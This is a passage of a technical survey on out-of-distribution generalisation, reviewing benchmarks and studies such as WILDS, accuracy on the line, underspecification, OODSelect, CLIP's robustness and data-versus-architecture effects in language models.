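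| Toxic comments, worst group | 92.2 | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

The specialised methods gave a clear improvement only on toxic comments, where each group consists of comments that mention a particular demographic. Some groups are rare in the training data, but all of them appear in it, which suits group DRO. CORAL and IRM improved results because Koh and colleagues implemented them in a way that showed the networks more examples from the minority groups.

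Koh and colleagues tuned every method on a validation set from domains used for neither training nor testing, such as a third set of cameras. This worked at least as well as tuning on ID data, whereas in DomainBed tuning on ID data had worked better than tuning on left-out domains. The difference may be because WILDS datasets tend to have many similar domains, while DomainBed's have a few very different ones.

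WILDS includes only datasets on which accuracy fell substantially, and leaves out others, such as street scenes from new locations, on which it hardly fell. It therefore shows that natural shifts can greatly reduce accuracy, but not how often they do.

### What the failed remedies implied

If spurious features cause most OOD failures, methods that discard them, such as IRM, should help. The benchmark results made that explanation less convincing but didn't refute it, because these methods can fail even if the explanation is right. IRM, for example, has known theoretical weaknesses and is hard to tune.

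The datasets may also have contained few spurious features for these methods to remove. According to Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, Coloured MNIST is the only one of their seven datasets in which the domain changes how an image should be labelled. In the other six, the domain changes how the images look but probably not how they should be labelled. A network trained without sketches can fail on them even if it doesn't rely on any spurious feature. But Beery's experiment with cropped pictures suggests that background mattered in at least one of those six datasets.

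### Accuracy on the line

Another finding from the same period seemed to count more directly against spurious correlations as an explanation. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 test conditions. On new test sets of ordinary photographs, classifiers with higher ImageNet accuracy nearly always had higher accuracy too, and a classifier's accuracy on ImageNet almost determined its accuracy on the new set.

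This makes it easy to overrate a method. Suppose one model scores 80 per cent on the original test and 75 on the new one, and another scores 90 and 76. The second is more accurate on the new data, but only because it is more accurate generally. Taori and colleagues therefore defined effective robustness as

ρ(f) = acc_OOD(f) − β(acc_ID(f)),

where β(x) is the OOD accuracy that an ordinary model with ID accuracy x would be expected to have. They estimated β by fitting a line to models trained without any special method. A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero, however accurate it is.

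Most methods for improving robustness left models on or near the line when the new images were natural photographs from a different collection. The main exceptions were some models trained on much more data. Robustness to artificial changes was a poor predictor of robustness to natural ones. Across models, effective robustness on a new version of the ImageNet test set had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to noise, blur and other corruptions, and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial changes.

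Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, extended the finding to satellite images, wildlife photographs and other data, using more than 3,000 trained models. They plotted OOD accuracy against ID accuracy after applying the probit transform, Φ⁻¹, to both. Φ is the normal probability function that appeared in the limit on extrapolation, so the transform turns an accuracy of 50 per cent into 0, 84 per cent into about 1 and 98 per cent into about 2. It stretches the ends of the scale, where a gain of one point is harder to achieve. On this scale the relation is close to

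Φ⁻¹(acc_OOD) = a · Φ⁻¹(acc_ID) + b.

For example, with a slope of 0.7 and b = 0, a model with 84 per cent ID accuracy would have 76 per cent OOD accuracy, and one with 98 per cent ID accuracy would have about 92 per cent.

A line fit some pairs of datasets much better than others. It accounted for 99.7 per cent of the variation among 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a later imitation of it, and for 98.4 per cent on satellite images. On camera-trap images, it accounted for 88.1 per cent among models pretrained on ImageNet, but only 53.6 per cent among models trained from scratch.

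On CIFAR-10, changing the network's size, the optimiser's settings, the length of training or the number of training examples moved a model along the line but not off it. Even nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the label of the most similar training image, fell on the same line as neural networks. Miller and colleagues suggest that architecture may not affect the gap, while pretraining on better data sometimes reduces it.

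### Why a line might appear

Miller and colleagues show how a line can arise in a simple model. The label y is +1 or −1, and the input is a list of d numbers with mean yμ and standard deviation σ in every direction. The shift changes the mean to y(αμ + βΔ) and the standard deviation to γσ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1. A linear classifier with weights θ, also of length 1, has an ID accuracy of Φ(θ·μ/σ). Putting the shifted values into the same formula gives

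Φ⁻¹(acc_OOD) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc_ID) + (β/(γσ)) · (θ·Δ).

In many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one, so θ·Δ is typically about 1/√d. The last term is therefore nearly zero, and every classifier lies close to a line with slope α/γ.

The result depends on the shift being unrelated to what the classifiers learned. A reversed spurious feature breaks this condition, because it shifts the data in a direction that some classifiers use more than others. Suppose there are two features, one core and one spurious, each with mean y and standard deviation 1, and the test data reverse the spurious one.

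| Weight on the spurious feature, relative to the core feature | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 84% |
| 0.41 | 90% | 71% |
| 1 | 92% | 50% |

Relying on the spurious feature raises ID accuracy and lowers OOD accuracy, so the line here slopes downward. Researchers who looked for this pattern in benchmarks usually found a steep upward line. Many concluded that harmful spurious correlations are uncommon in practice, and that developers who want OOD accuracy should mostly work on ID accuracy.

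That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A line describes how models differ from one another. If they all rely on the same shortcut to about the same degree, they all lose accuracy when it fails, but the more capable ones may still be more accurate than the rest, which produces an upward line that lies lower on the graph. This is plausible because networks with quite different architectures can share a preference, as they did for colour in Scimeca and colleagues' experiments.

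Miller and colleagues were more careful than some who cited them. They limited their advice about choosing models to shifts that produce a line, and reported several that don't. On tumour images from a new hospital, models with 95 per cent ID accuracy had OOD accuracies from about 50 to 95 per cent. When they added random noise to CIFAR-10 images, a line accounted for only 44 per cent of the variation. When they gave the noise the same covariance as the images, so that neighbouring pixels varied together as they do in photographs, a line accounted for 93 per cent.

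### Models that differ only by chance

If ID accuracy determined OOD accuracy, models with the same ID score would behave alike on new data. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) tested this in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They took BERT, a language model pretrained on a large collection of text, and trained 100 copies to decide whether one sentence implies another. All the copies started from the same pretrained parameters and were trained on the same examples. Only the initial weights of the readout and the order of the examples differed.

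On new in-distribution examples, all 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a test set designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts. One such shortcut is to predict that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. That rule often works on the training data, but "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On examples that swap subject and object in this way, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

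HANS has three categories of example that contradict a shortcut, and the runs varied widely mainly in the one about shared words, where scores ranged from 5 to 55 per cent. No run scored above 24 per cent in the other two. One of these contains sentences such as "the doctor near the actor danced", which a model might wrongly take to imply that the actor danced. The copies therefore had some shortcuts in common, but how strongly each relied on the shared-word shortcut varied by chance.

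According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later work found that the copies that handled shared words fairly well and those that failed lie in separate basins of the loss, so moving the parameters in a straight line from one kind of copy to the other passes through settings with a higher loss. McCoy and colleagues suggest either giving models stronger inductive biases, so that they reliably learn the better solution, or using training data that cover more kinds of sentence, so that the worse solution no longer fits. These alternatives correspond to the two sides of the old dispute.

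In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found similar variation in many other systems. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with equally good ID scores. They distinguish this from a structural conflict, in which the model with the best ID score has to use a spurious feature. Coloured MNIST has a structural conflict because its noisy labels make colour a more accurate predictor than shape in training. In an underspecified problem, a model that would work out of distribution is among those with the best ID scores, but the training procedure doesn't favour it.

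In a standard model of an epidemic, for example, early cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. The growth rate is 0.2 per day if β = 0.3 and D = 10, and also if β = 0.25 and D = 20. Both pairs fit the early case numbers equally well, but the first puts about 30 per cent of the population infected at the peak and the second about 48 per cent. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to early cases, starting the fit from different parameter values, some of the predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude.

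They next trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial parameters and other random parts of training. ID accuracy averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, accuracy averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a copy's ID accuracy was a poor predictor of its accuracy on these versions. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual positions and settings, the standard deviation was only 0.2 points.

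The medical results show a similar but weaker pattern. The performance of ten copies of a network for detecting eye disease varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. Among ten copies of a skin-disease classifier, accuracy seemed to vary systematically for one skin type, but D'Amour and colleagues describe this result as exploratory. They also built 1,000 linear models to predict eye pressure from genes, each using a different selection from groups of closely correlated genetic variants. The models' scores on British patients had a rank correlation of only 0.135 with their scores on patients of other backgrounds, so the problem is not limited to neural networks.

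Chance can also affect how much a model relies on a stereotype. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. They measured whether each model considered "a doctor is walking" closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between these preferences and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models, although they all did about equally well on the task.

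These results conflict with accuracy on the line less than they seem to. Miller and colleagues compared models that ranged from poor to excellent, so a few points of scatter hardly affected the fit. D'Amour and colleagues held ID accuracy nearly constant, so they saw only the scatter. The kind of test also matters. HANS isolates sentences on which a particular shortcut gives the wrong answer, whereas the imitation of CIFAR-10 contains much the same mixture of images as the original. After Koh and colleagues excluded two WILDS datasets scored on small groups, OOD scores varied only slightly more between runs than ID scores, with average standard deviations of 2.6 and 2.0 points.

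### Lines that slope the other way

On some real datasets, models with higher ID accuracy tend to have lower OOD accuracy. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found such cases in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, when they compared a more varied selection of models than earlier studies had. They also point out that the usual procedure of selecting models by ID accuracy hides this trade-off, because researchers discard the models that have lower ID accuracy but better OOD accuracy.

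Wrong labels can also reverse the line, so that models with higher in-distribution accuracy have lower OOD accuracy. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can happen when the training data contain both label noise and many nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task. The paper proves a lower bound on a linear classifier's OOD error under these conditions. A model probably has to use nuisance features to fit wrong labels, which may do little harm until the shift changes those features. Shortcuts can make this worse by displacing the core features, which leaves the model with more nuisance features to use.

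Bell and colleagues reported in 2024 that benchmarks designed specifically around spurious correlations disagree substantially, so the best method on one can do poorly on another. They concluded that some of these benchmarks do not meaningfully measure a method's performance.

A benchmark can also miss a shortcut if none of its domains reverses the correlation behind it. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* (2022) shows this with Coloured MNIST. Methods do well in the two domains where colour has its usual relation to the label and badly in the one where the relation is reversed. Adding another domain with the usual relation leaves that failure in place, but adding a second reversed domain brings the worst accuracy much closer to the typical accuracy. The same methods can therefore look fragile or fairly robust depending on which domains the benchmark includes. The paper introducing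 NICO++, a later image benchmark that measures covariate and concept shift separately, found that earlier datasets covered only a narrow range of shifts.

In a 2025 theoretical paper, Salaudeen and colleagues recommend prioritizing datasets that do not show accuracy on the line. If the most accurate model in distribution is also the best out of distribution, a benchmark gives little reason to prefer a method that avoids shortcuts over one that fits the training distribution better.

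### OODSelect

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for failures hidden inside the existing benchmarks. An invented example shows how an average can hide them. Three models have ID accuracies of 70, 80 and 90 per cent, and they get 50, 60 and 70 of 100 OOD images right. This looks like accuracy on the line. But the 100 images could consist of two sets:

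| ID accuracy | Right, out of 70 images | Right, out of the other 30 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| 80% | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| 90% | 60 | 10 | 70 |

On the 30 images, the best ID model is the worst. Salaudeen and colleagues developed a method called OODSelect to find such sets without knowing what the images have in common. It works as follows:

1. Train many varied models on the same ID data and measure each one's ID accuracy, using the probit transform.
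2. Record whether each model classifies each OOD example correctly.
3. Choose a number S, and search for the S examples on which OOD accuracy has the most negative correlation with ID accuracy.
4. Repeat the search for other values of S to see how large such a set can be.
5. Measure the correlation on the chosen examples again, using models that played no part in the search.

There are far too many possible sets to try them all. OODSelect therefore gives each example j a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1, and uses gradient descent to minimise

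corr(acc_ID, acc_OOD(s)) + λ · (S − Σⱼ sⱼ)².

The first part is the correlation across models, with OOD accuracy calculated from the weighted examples. The second part keeps the total weight close to S.

The table shows the largest set for each dataset on which the correlation was −0.3 or lower.

| OOD data | Examples | Largest set with a negative correlation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
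| Toxic comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumour images, one hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Tumour images, another hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| VLCS (everyday photographs) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camera traps | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS (sketches) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

In the most striking result, models learned from four collections of X-rays to tell whether a patient had any of a list of conditions, and were tested OOD on a fifth. The correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.86 over all the OOD images but −0.60 on the chosen 55,000. PACS was close to the opposite extreme, with only about 6 per cent of its sketches forming such a set. The correlation was already near zero when the set grew to 60 per cent of the sketches.

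The correlation is negative on three quarters of the X-rays. Since the overall trend is upward, accuracy on the remaining 16,433 images must rise by more than three points for every point lost on the 55,000. The correlation measures how consistently accuracy falls, not how far, so a correlation of −0.60 could come from a large or small loss.

### Did the search create the effect?

One objection is that Salaudeen and colleagues searched specifically for images that showed a negative correlation. With thousands of images to choose from, a search might find a set on which the better models do worse just by chance.

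Several controls suggest that the negative correlations are unlikely to be due to chance. Each set was checked on different models from those used to find it. The negative correlation on X-rays persisted, but was weaker, when the two groups of models had entirely different architectures. Random sets of images still showed the upward trend. Sets chosen separately at different sizes overlapped more than chance would predict. Choosing the images least like the training data, as measured by the image model CLIP, did not produce the same negative correlations.

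Salaudeen and colleagues also tested the images that models most often got wrong. The correlation on those images was close to zero, which they take as evidence that OODSelect isn't just finding difficult or mislabelled images. This control is weaker than it seems, because accuracy can't vary much on images that almost every model gets wrong. Some labelling errors could also produce a negative correlation without any shortcut. For instance, better models might correctly recognise a condition that the official label misses, and be marked wrong for it. The X-rays that OODSelect chose don't simply come from one class, since 39 per cent of them are labelled "no finding", compared with 38 per cent of the full set.

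The choice of test images has distorted the trend before. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that one ResNet-50 had misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than that network scored close to chance on it, while among better models each extra point on ImageNet brought at least eight points on ImageNet-A. This bend in the trend came from how the images were selected. OODSelect uses many models and checks its choices on others, but it still selects images by their effect on the trend, so the shares in the table are the largest that the search could find. They do not measure how likely a new hospital is to see the same reversal.

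Some researchers would also question whether a correlation that helps on the OOD data as a whole should be called spurious. Salaudeen and colleagues give the example of a stereotype about gender and occupation that holds in both the training and test data. A model that uses the stereotype can have good average accuracy on both and still perform poorly on people who don't fit it. If those people count as a distribution of interest, the feature is spurious regardless of the model's average accuracy.

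If we knew what the chosen images had in common, someone could collect more like them and test the models again. For the X-rays there is a partial answer. A category of less common conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs, appeared in 68 per cent of the chosen set, compared with 61 per cent overall. The other image datasets mostly lack such records, so Salaudeen and colleagues asked AI models to describe how the chosen images differed. The suggestions for camera traps included frost, motion blur and glare, which are plausible, but those for the everyday photographs in VLCS implausibly included "x-ray or radiographic".

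## Larger and more varied training data (from 2021)

In the studies of accuracy on the line, the main models above the line had trained on much more data than the rest. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, an image model that scored far above the line on several tests. CLIP's training differed from that of earlier classifiers in several ways, so other researchers investigated which difference mattered. They also asked whether CLIP could handle unfamiliar kinds of image or had seen every kind during training.

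### How CLIP broke the pattern

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images from the web, each with the text that accompanied it. CLIP consists of an image network and a text network, which both turn their input into a list of numbers. In a batch of N pairs, let uᵢ be the list for the i-th image and vᵢ the list for its text, both scaled to length 1. Training minimises

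−(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(uᵢ·vᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(uᵢ·vⱼ / τ) ]

plus the same expression with images and texts swapped. The product uᵢ·vⱼ measures how similar image i is to text j, and τ sets how much small differences in similarity count. This contrastive loss is low when each image is more similar to its own text than to the other texts in the batch.

To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a cow" and "a photo of a camel" and picks the most similar one. Researchers can therefore test it on ImageNet's categories without training it on ImageNet, which they call zero-shot classification. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, give these accuracies for one of the smaller CLIP models:

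| Test set | Contents | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Ordinary photographs | 63.4% |
| ImageNetV2 | A later imitation of ImageNet | 56.0% |
| ObjectNet | Objects at odd angles and in odd places | 44.1% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches | 42.3% |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, sculptures and other renditions | 69.2% |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong | 31.4% |

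Some of these sets cover fewer categories than ImageNet, so comparing CLIP with other models is more useful than comparing the rows directly. Models trained on ImageNet that reach 68 per cent accuracy on it score only about 14 per cent on the sketches. CLIP got 42 per cent of the sketches right despite a lower ImageNet score. Radford and colleagues found that their models reduced the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on shifted data by up to 75 per cent.

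Radford and colleagues had reason to expect some improvement, because a model that never trains on ImageNet can't learn correlations that hold only there. It can still learn spurious correlations that its own training data share with the test. To see what training on ImageNet would do, they kept CLIP's features fixed and fitted a new readout to ImageNet's labels. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4 per cent. But accuracy fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 2.8 on ImageNet Sketch, and CLIP lost almost all of its advantage over other models with the same ImageNet accuracy. The features had not changed, so the new readout must have caused the loss. The researchers wondered whether it had learned spurious correlations, but said they had no confident answer.

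CLIP also did badly on a much easier task. It recognised only 88 per cent of the handwritten digits in MNIST, fewer than a linear classifier trained on the raw pixels. Radford and colleagues searched the training data and found almost no images like these digits. They concluded that CLIP "does little to address the underlying problem of brittle generalization" and that it gets around the problem by training on so much data that most test images are no longer out of distribution.

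### Separating the possible causes

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, considered five explanations for CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, the distribution they came from, the captions, the wording of the prompts used at test time, and the contrastive loss. They compared models by effective robustness, which is accuracy under distribution shift beyond what a model's ImageNet accuracy predicts.

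They ruled out the number of images because earlier work had found that training on a random part of a dataset moved models along the line but not off it.

To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues needed images with both captions and class labels. Many ImageNet photographs came from Flickr, so they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of them. They then trained one network on the images and this text, using CLIP's method, and another with the same image architecture on the same images with class labels. The two kinds of model fell on roughly the same line, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from the text network of OpenAI's CLIP made the captioned model more accurate but no more robust. The models trained on the captions alone reached at most about 32 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, so the conclusion depends on the line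 continuing at higher accuracies.

To test the effect of the training distribution, Fang and colleagues used YFCC, a collection of about 15 million captioned Flickr images on which CLIP's method produces robust models. They first trained a network on the images alone, using SimCLR, which matches altered versions of the same picture. They then trained it as an ordinary classifier on the 11 per cent of images whose text named exactly one ImageNet category. Neither step used a language model. The network scored 35.7 per cent on ImageNet and an average of 18.8 per cent on the shifted sets, close to the 37.9 and 19.9 per cent of a CLIP model trained on the same collection. Its effective robustness was also similar.

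The experiments did not support the last two explanations either. In more than a hundred trials with different phrases, including some padded with random words, effective robustness rose only when accuracy fell, and the gain was about what mixing in random guesses would produce. Models trained with several contrastive methods on ImageNet images alone had little or no effective robustness.

Fang and colleagues concluded that the training distribution accounts for nearly all of CLIP's robustness, and that captions help only by letting developers train on varied, unlabelled images. The experiments are good evidence that the choice of images matters more than the captions. The evidence that diversity is the reason is weaker, because ImageNet and YFCC differ in many ways and the study did not vary diversity on its own.

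In later comparisons, the learner appears to matter more. Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on 2.4 million labelled images from four sources. On a task with 100 categories, it was about as accurate on shifted images as a CLIP model with the same image architecture trained on 400 million images. This agrees with Fang and colleagues' conclusion that neither captions nor an enormous dataset is essential. But Feuer and colleagues also found that architecture, model size and image resolution can have substantial effects. They measured average accuracy on shifted images rather than distance from the line, so a change that improves accuracy everywhere counts as an improvement in their study but not in the earlier one.

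### Robust to what?

Effective robustness depends on which dataset researchers treat as in-distribution. The usual comparison uses ImageNet accuracy as the baseline, even though CLIP was not trained on ImageNet. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) describes an investigation that used YFCC as the baseline instead and found that no model, including CLIP, was significantly more robust than the others. Part of CLIP's apparent general robustness to distribution shift may therefore reflect how specialised ImageNet-trained models are to ImageNet.

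Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, separated the shift into visual factors. They compared 84 CLIP models with 127 models trained without captions, using ImageNet photographs labelled with what is unusual about each one. At a given overall accuracy, the CLIP models did better than the others on six of the ten factors, including unusual textures, colours and shapes, but worse when the object was in an unusual pose or only partly visible. On unusual backgrounds, the factor behind the cow and camel example, they followed the same trend as the other models.

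The training source again made a large difference. CLIP models trained on different collections followed different trends, but those trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion images from LAION, an open collection of captioned web images, all followed the same one. Architecture also mattered for at least one kind of change. When Tu and colleagues simulated three-dimensional effects such as a shift in focus, CLIP models with convolutional image networks were more stable than those with transformers.

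### Had CLIP already seen the test?

Web collections contain sketches, paintings and cartoons, so a sketch may be out of distribution for a model trained on ImageNet but not for CLIP. Radford and colleagues looked for copies of test images in CLIP's training data and found that the overlap rarely changed a score by more than 0.1 points. Training images that closely resembled the test images, without being copies, might still have raised CLIP's scores.

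In their 2023 study, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed the lookalikes and trained CLIP again. They used about 200 million images from LAION and added ImageNet's training images. To measure the similarity s of two images, they compared the lists of numbers that an existing CLIP model produced for them. For each test image t, they removed every LAION image x with

s(t, x) > max s(t, z), over all ImageNet training images z.

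After this, the test images were no closer to the new training set than to ImageNet. For the sketches, the rule removed 8.3 million images, and accuracy dropped from 50.2 to 44.8 per cent. An ImageNet-trained model with the same ImageNet accuracy would score about 30 points lower. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that lookalikes explain only a small part of CLIP's performance.

But the rule left many sketches in the training data. If the test contained a sketch of a dog, the rule removed similar sketches of dogs but kept sketches of cats and chairs. A network can use those to learn how sketches differ from photographs, and can learn about dogs from the photographs.

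Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, therefore removed the whole style. They labelled thousands of images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mostly by whether the images preserved fine texture, and trained a classifier to sort the rest. At least 6.4 per cent of the images left after the earlier removal of lookalikes were renditions. They then built a training set of 57 million natural images and compared it with others of the same size. They also cleaned the test sets, some of which contained images of the wrong kind.

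| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random selection from LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Replacing fewer than a quarter of the training images with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and barely lowered accuracy on natural images. On most rendition tests, the model trained without renditions scored about 40% as high as a model trained on a random selection of images. This ratio hardly changed between 4 million and 57 million training images, so adding more photographs did not make up for the missing renditions.

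This result shows that most of CLIP's apparent OOD ability on renditions came from training on renditions. It overturns the most natural reading of the 2023 study, that training on a large, varied collection had taught CLIP to handle styles it had not seen. The photographs did help a little, since a model trained on more of them needed fewer added renditions to reach a given accuracy. The finding covers only one kind of shift, a fairly large one, and doesn't show that training on varied photographs is equally unhelpful for new cameras or places.

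### When a mixture is less robust

In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested whether combining data sources helps, as might be expected if the benefit comes from covering more kinds of image. They used six sources of captioned images, including Flickr, Wikipedia, Reddit and the stock-photo company Shutterstock. No source was best for everything. Models trained on Shutterstock images did best on sketches, for example, and models trained on Reddit images had the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet.

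They then trained CLIP models on half YFCC and half LAION, keeping the total at 15 million images. These models fell on a line between the lines for the two sources, so they were less robust than models trained on the better source alone. Using all 30 million images from both sources made the models more accurate, but they stayed on the same line.

A simple linear model shows why. Suppose each source has a direction θ that separates its two classes, and that the two test sets have directions θ₁ (the reference test) and θ₂ (the shifted test). Let ρ₁ and ρ₂ measure how strong the signal is in each test relative to the noise. After the probit transform, classifiers trained on that source fall close to a line through the origin with slope

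cos(θ₂, θ) · ρ₂ / (cos(θ₁, θ) · ρ₁),

where cos(a, b) is the cosine of the angle between two directions. The number of training examples and the noisiness of the training algorithm affect both accuracies by the same factor, so they cancel out. Combining two sources averages their directions, which gives an intermediate slope.

For example, suppose the signal is equally strong in both tests and their directions are 60 degrees apart. A source that points the same way as the reference test has a slope of 0.5, and a source halfway between the tests has a slope of 1. An equal mix of the two sources points 15 degrees away from the reference test and has a slope of 0.73. At a reference accuracy of 84 per cent, accuracy on the shifted test is 69 per cent for the first source, 84 per cent for the second and 77 per cent for the mix.

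The mixture does better than the worse source but not as well as the better one. A developer should therefore favour the source that suits the expected shift, if it is known. Otherwise a mixture may still be useful, because the best source for sketches is not the best for odd camera angles. Nguyen and colleagues also prove that, in this linear setting, models trained on a noisy source become more robust if the source is first filtered with an already robust model.

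### The same question for language models

Does data also matter more than design in language models? Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, examined more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved at different points in training. They measured each model's loss on general text and on the correct answers to test questions. A low loss means that the model gave the actual text a high probability. For models with the same training setup, the two losses followed a curve of the form

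L_test ≈ K · (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test,

where the two E terms are the lowest losses that models trained on that data could reach, and K and κ set the shape of the curve. Better models move down the curve. A change that matters for generalisation puts models on a different curve, much as effective robustness puts an image classifier above the line.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues changed the setup one part at a time:

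- Pretraining data: switching between FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages), C4 (general web pages) and The Pile (a mixture of sources) moved the curve substantially.
- Tokenizer, which splits text into pieces: a minor effect.
- Architecture: a slight effect, even between Llama, a transformer, and Mamba, which carries information forward step by step.
- Model size, the length of text the model reads at once, and optimiser settings: almost no effect.

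The table compares models with about 420 million parameters after roughly 8 billion tokens (pieces of text) of training.

| Training text | Architecture | Loss on general text | Loss on test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |

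Changing Mamba's training text from FineWeb-Edu to C4 barely changed its loss on general text but raised its loss on test questions by 0.87, while changing the architecture moved the test loss by at most 0.16. About two thirds of the 0.87 increase comes from MMLU, a test made up of exam questions. The C4 model had the lower loss on two of the five tests, both about everyday situations. As with CLIP and renditions, part of the benefit of "better" data probably comes from its resemblance to the test.

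### Were the architectures different enough?

Llama and Mamba have surprisingly similar curves, given how differently they process text. But both learn to predict the next token from the same text in the same format, and researchers developed both designs because they work well on language. The study raises the possibility that today's architectures have very similar inductive biases. If they do, we can learn little about how much bias matters by swapping one for another, just as comparing three image networks that shared a preference for colour could not show where the preference came from.

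The comparison of optimisers was narrower still. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tried Adam and AdamW, but excluded the Adam runs because they generally failed to converge. The result therefore covers only different settings of AdamW, not the choice between SGD and Muon, which affected what small networks learned from digits with a telltale pixel.

Averages can also hide differences between architectures. In the comparisons on FineWeb-Edu and C4, Llama always had a lower loss than Mamba on text from The Pile, which neither had trained on, even when the two did equally well on their own training source. The gap was small, at most 0.17. Larger differences appear when researchers design a task to reveal them. Aguilar and colleagues found that changing the position encoding, which is part of the inductive bias under the definition used here, could take a transformer or a Mamba model from near-total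 failure to near-perfect accuracy beyond its training range. *LLMs on the Line* is good evidence that a developer choosing among standard designs should worry more about data than about design, but it doesn't show what an unusual design could do.

### When more data cannot help

In 2022 Robert Kirk and David Krueger argued that scale alone may not solve the problem, however large and varied the dataset. Their argument concerned ordinary training on a fixed dataset, which was how developers then produced large models. The difficulty arises when the label depends on something missing from the model's input.

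In their example, a model predicts whether people will buy ice cream from whether they are wearing shorts. The weather affects both, but the model does not see it. *OOD misgeneralisation is unlikely to be a direct x-risk from superintelligence*, a reply to Kirk and Krueger, quotes their figures: someone in shorts buys ice cream with a probability of 90 per cent if it is sunny and 25 per cent if it isn't. If a share s of the people in shorts are out in the sun, then

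P(ice cream | shorts) = 0.90 · s + 0.25 · (1 − s) = 0.25 + 0.65 · s.

Suppose s is 0.8 in one town and 0.2 in another. The right prediction for someone in shorts is 77 per cent in the first town and 38 per cent in the second. A model trained on equal amounts of data from both learns to predict 57.5 per cent, which is wrong in both places. If it has to give a yes or no answer, it predicts yes in both towns. In the cloudy town, that is right only 38 per cent of the time, while always predicting no would be right 62 per cent.

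A million more examples in the same proportions would only make the estimate of 57.5 per cent more precise. Including the cloudy town doesn't solve the problem either, because if a tenth of the examples come from there, the model learns 73 per cent. Ordinary training gives the right answer for a town only if the training data as a whole are as sunny as that town, or if the inputs identify the town each example comes from. This is concept shift, and it explains why IRM keeps its environments separate.

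The error gets worse if someone uses the model to make decisions. People wearing shorts are more likely to want ice cream, but persuading people to wear shorts won't make them want it, and may make them want it less because they will be cooler. Kirk and Krueger were most concerned about the step from predicting to acting, because a system that acts creates situations that its training data did not contain.

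Kirk and Krueger listed three objections. The first is that the correct causal account of the world is also the best way to predict a large dataset, so a large enough model will find it. They thought this possible but speculative, and doubted that training loss would ever get low enough to require the causal account. The second is that the training data will be so broad that nothing remains out of distribution, which they considered unlikely for tasks that people can't do themselves. The third is that developers can keep training a model after they deploy it. They accepted that this might work for prediction, but doubted that it could keep up with sudden changes caused by the model's own actions. They thought the most important open question was how well later training can correct spurious correlations from pretraining.

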